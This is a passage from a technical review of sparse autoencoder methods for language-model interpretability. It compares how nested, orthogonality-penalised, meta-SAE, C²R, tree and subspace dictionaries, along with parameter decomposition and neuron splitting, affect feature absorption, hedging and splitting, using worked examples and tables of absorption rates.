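For the same parent and child, a single latent with no bias and one unit vector as both encoder and output vector has the lowest squared error when that vector is 0.92w1 + 0.38w2. Its average error is then 0.059, compared with 0.1 for a latent that points along the parent's direction. But it represents the parent feature less accurately. When the parent occurs without the child, the latent fires at 0.92 and still writes 0.35 of the child's direction.

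A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this. The child never occurs without the parent, so adding the child's direction to the encoder doesn't make the latent fire more often. If the two features are positively correlated but each sometimes occurs alone, a strong penalty can help. If they are negatively correlated, the latent acquires a negative component of the feature it doesn't represent, and the penalty again makes no difference. In a narrow dictionary, a latent may therefore seem to suppress a feature only because that feature seldom occurs with the one the latent represents.

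To look for hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, then continued training both these and copies without the extra latents. If an old latent had been hedging, its output vector should lose the part that a new latent covers. At every width from 128 to 65,536, the old output vectors moved along the new latents' directions more than along random ones. The effect was much larger at 4,096 latents or fewer. In one case, they added a single latent, which came to respond to style sheets in HTML. The old latent that lost most of this direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that mainly appears in links to style sheets.

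Nested SAEs therefore reduce absorption but increase hedging. Hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent's encoder vector, while absorption subtracts it. Chanin and colleagues used this to balance the two effects by giving the inner levels less weight in the loss. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 made the effects almost cancel. For Gemma, they gave each level about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. These SAEs did better on several benchmarks than both ordinary and standard nested SAEs, and absorption remained low. However, the researchers show that a single weight can't always balance the effects for every parent and child, so some latents will still hedge and others absorb.

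### Keeping output vectors apart

Absorption makes the output vectors of parent and child more alike, so a penalty on similar output vectors should discourage it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) introduced such a penalty in *OrtSAE*. To save computation, the method divides the dictionary into random blocks and compares latents only within each block. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that OrtSAE reduced absorption from 19% to 8% on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

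This supports the view that absorption depends on overlapping output vectors, but overlap can be correct. A penalty on overlap would push apart the base64 latents for letters and digits, although they rightly predict mostly the same tokens. A dictionary can also avoid the penalty without separating the features, because perpendicular vectors can still share a parent's direction, as in the earlier tied SAE.

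Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, instead penalises output vectors that a second, smaller dictionary can reconstruct. Leask and colleagues had trained such a meta-SAE on a finished dictionary. Levinson trains the two in alternation. For ten steps, the main SAE learns from the network's activations while the meta-SAE stays fixed. For the next five, the meta-SAE learns to reconstruct the main SAE's current output vectors. The main SAE's loss includes the average over all latents of

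p_i = exp(−‖d_i − d̂_i‖² / σ²)

where d̂_i is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of the output vector d_i, and σ² sets how quickly the penalty falls as the reconstruction gets worse. A perfect reconstruction gives a penalty of 1 and a very poor one a penalty near 0.

On layer 20 of GPT-2 large, this penalty caused some latents to split. The ordinary SAE had one latent for "too", which fired on both "too hot" and "me too", while the SAE trained with the penalty had one for each meaning. A latent for "let" split into three, for suggestions, changes of topic and permission. The penalty does not refer to word meanings, but a language model probably has to distinguish these uses to predict the next word. In these cases the broad latent was less accurate than the narrower ones, so a method that merged the split latents would have made the dictionary worse.

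The overall improvement is small. Levinson scored latents by how well a written description predicts where they fire, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect. The average rose from 0.230 to 0.248, but only 51.6% of matched latents improved. The latent for "me too" scored 0.17, far below the mixed latent's 0.73. The average strength of correlation between latents' firing was 7.5% lower than in the baseline SAE, but four other SAEs trained without the penalty also had lower values than the baseline, and the reduction is only about 2% relative to their average. The squared reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. Levinson didn't measure absorption, so we don't know whether the new latents have such exceptions.

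### Comparing activations across inputs

An ordinary sparsity penalty treats each input separately. Jin and colleagues argue that this is the main cause of absorption, and their method, C²R, looks at how latents fire across a whole batch. It treats a latent's activations on all inputs in the batch as one vector z_i and takes its length, the square root of the sum of squares. For latent i and the latent j with the most similar output vector, the penalty is

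ρ² (‖z_i‖ + ‖z_j‖)

where ρ is the cosine similarity of the two output vectors, or zero if that is negative.

The next table applies this to a batch of ten inputs. Two contain the parent feature without its child, one contains both, and seven contain neither. All output vectors have length 1.

| | Parent latent on the three inputs | Child latent on the three inputs | Sum of activations | ‖z_i‖ + ‖z_j‖ |
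|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 4 | 2.73 |
| Absorbed | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1.41 | 3.41 | 2.83 |

Absorption lowers the sum of activations but usually raises the sum of lengths. Each length is a square root, which grows more slowly as the number under it gets larger, so adding the shared activation to the more active latent, usually the parent, increases the sum less. But if the parent occurred alone only once and with its child twice, the lengths would add up to 3.15 for separate latents and 3.00 after absorption, so this part of the penalty would favour absorption. Jin and colleagues derived a related condition for their method to work, and it held for 88% of the absorbing pairs they examined.

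As Jin and colleagues raised the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 10, absorption fell steadily from 19% to 4%. Reconstruction stayed stable up to a weight of 5, which they chose for their main experiments.

It is harder to tell which part of the penalty is responsible. Separate latents in the example have perpendicular output vectors, so ρ is zero and they incur no penalty however they fire. C²R therefore also penalises similar output vectors, much as OrtSAE does. Without the factor ρ², absorption was still only 5%, which suggests that the lengths have an effect of their own. But that version badly damaged the reconstruction, so its low absorption may have an undesirable cause. In five training runs on the same layer, absorption averaged 6.6% with C²R and 8.2% with OrtSAE, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals.

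### Assigning parents to latents

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat et al., 2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. The latents are arranged in two or four levels, and each latent below the top level can have a parent from a higher level. A latent with a parent can fire only if that parent fires. As in a nested SAE, the top level has to reconstruct the input alone, the top two levels have to reconstruct it together, and so on. From time to time during training, the method assigns new parents to latents that never fire, favouring parents that are active where the reconstruction error is large.

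This rule prevents complete absorption between a latent and its assigned parent, but it doesn't ensure that their meanings are related. In one Tree SAE, a latent for time words such as "today" and "morning" was paired with a child-like latent that fired on "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent also fired weakly on those words, so the pair met the condition. Another latent had no recognisable meaning and fired on about 20% of tokens, including almost all the tokens on which many narrower latents fired.

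Cao and colleagues therefore propose a second condition. They train a linear probe to recognise the inputs on which the child fires, and both output vectors must point in a similar direction to the probe. In their test, a pair passes if both vectors are among the five in the dictionary that match the probe best. On layer 5 of GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs had substantially more pairs that passed than nested or TopK SAEs. They had about as little absorption as nested SAEs and reconstructed the activations more accurately. The main drawbacks are that more latents never fire and that some assigned pairs still fail the test.

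The training objective encourages parents and children to reconstruct the same inputs together, which is close to what the test measures. A high pass rate therefore shows that the method works as intended, but it is weaker evidence that the network organises its features in a tree. The structure also allows each latent at most one parent, but a latent such as the one for "the" in physics would need two.

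### Giving a latent several directions

If dictionaries split features because each latent has only one output vector, latents with several output vectors should split them less. Dalili and Mahdavi tested this with subspace SAEs, which replace single latents with small groups. An active group can combine its output vectors in any proportion, and the SAE keeps only the groups that respond most strongly to the input. A penalty also discourages each group from using more dimensions than it needs. If two groups divided a feature between them, both would need all of its dimensions, and the penalty would count those dimensions twice. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, for a single feature and a weak enough penalty, the best solution uses only one group.

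In the parent and child example, one group with the output vectors w1 and w2 reconstructs every input exactly. It counts as one active group whether or not the child is present, so silencing the parent would not reduce the number of active groups. Results on layer 7 of GPT-2 small are consistent with this, with absorption of 4.6% in a subspace SAE and 11.4% in a TopK SAE trained on the same data. The subspace SAE explained slightly less variance (98.9%, compared with 99.3%).

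One group of six output vectors responded to days, months, seasons and years, whereas earlier researchers had found 35 latents for days, months and years in an ordinary SAE. Differences between these concepts are now differences in position within the group, where the seasons appear in their cyclic order. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that they can't yet interpret these positions in general. Six vectors also miss some of the variation, since the activations for these concepts need 14 dimensions to cover 90% of their variance.

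### How much absorption falls

The next table lists absorption rates from first-letter tests. Rates depend on the model, the layer and the number of active latents, so only figures in the same row are comparable. The Gemma figures for layer 12 with 100 active latents are averages over five training runs.

| Model and layer | Source | BatchTopK | Nested | OrtSAE | C²R | Subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
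| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12, 40 active latents | Bussmann and colleagues | 49% | 5% | – | – | – |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12, 100 active | Jin and colleagues | 19.1% | 3.6% | 8.2% | 6.6% | – |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20, 100 active | Jin and colleagues | 10.9% | 2.1% | 3.5% | 2.6% | – |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 20, 100 active | Jin and colleagues | 14.7% | 3.5% | 9.8% | 4.1% | – |
| Qwen3 8B, layer 20, 100 active | Jin and colleagues | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% | – |
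| GPT-2 small, layer 7 | Dalili and Mahdavi | 19.2% | – | – | – | 4.6% |

Nested SAEs have the lowest absorption rate in every row that includes them except the Qwen3 row, where absorption is rare in all designs. Jin and colleagues nevertheless prefer C²R because it preserves the network's behaviour better. They measure this by replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction and comparing the next-token probabilities, with 1 as a perfect score. On layer 12 of Gemma, nested SAEs scored 0.960 and C²R 0.963, a real but very small difference. On layer 20, the two scored the same.

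The same experiments provide little evidence about splitting. With 100 active latents on layer 12, all four designs averaged between 1.04 and 1.10 latents per letter. Bussmann and colleagues found the drop from three latents to one at 40 active latents, where there is more pressure to use fewer of them.

### Decomposing weights instead of activations

All of these methods decompose activations, and an SAE can always add a latent for another combination of features. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) instead decompose the network's weights. They look for components that sum to the original weights, with only a few simple components needed to reproduce the network's output on any one input. Because the sum is fixed, adding a component requires changing others, which is a reason to expect less splitting.

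The fixed total doesn't rule out splitting by itself, however. Suppose a linear layer has the weights W_A + W_B, where W_A processes only feature A and W_B only feature B. We could replace these two components with three:

- "A only": W_A − W_B
- "B only": W_B − W_A
- "A and B": W_A + W_B

The three components still add up to W_A + W_B, and each input now needs only one of them. This is the same division as in a split dictionary. The simplicity requirement counts against this division because each component contains the weights for both features.

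As a further safeguard, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) requires the output to stay the same when training switches unneeded components partly on or off at random. In the example, switching on "B only" when the input contains just A would subtract A's contribution from the output, so the split version would fail this requirement.

Both methods recovered the known components of small artificial networks. Because the components must add up to the network's actual weights, they are tied more closely to the network than an SAE's latents are. But these tests mostly used features that occur independently, so they don't show how the methods handle strict parent and child features.

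### Splitting neurons on purpose

*Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2026) describes a method that splits the network's own neurons. It replaces one neuron with several and divides the original neuron's connections among them without overlap. The network then has more neurons but the same number of nonzero weights.

Suppose a neuron should fire if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, or if x₃ and x₄ are both 1. A single neuron could compute

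ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 1)

This gives 1 when only x₁ and x₂ are present, as it should. But it also gives 1 when only x₁ and x₃ are present, although neither condition is met. Two neurons can divide the same four input weights:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and ReLU(x₃ + x₄ − 1)

Now x₁ and x₃ together activate neither neuron, so the interference between the two conditions is gone.

On logic problems of this kind, dividing neurons according to the conditions reduced interference and raised accuracy. Random divisions produced much of the same improvement. With two new neurons, a random division separates any given pair of inputs about half the time, so it removes many accidental overlaps but also separates some inputs that belong together. The gains were largest when many features had to share few neurons. Accuracy also rose in image classifiers that used the outputs of CLIP, a model trained on images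 and their captions.

A random division can't follow a hierarchy of concepts that the network already has, so most of the benefit probably comes from reduced crowding. Reduced crowding is a different reason for splitting than the sparsity penalty in SAEs, and it may help explain why a network with enough neurons would develop several narrow detectors for one concept. But the researchers imposed the division, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would produce it.
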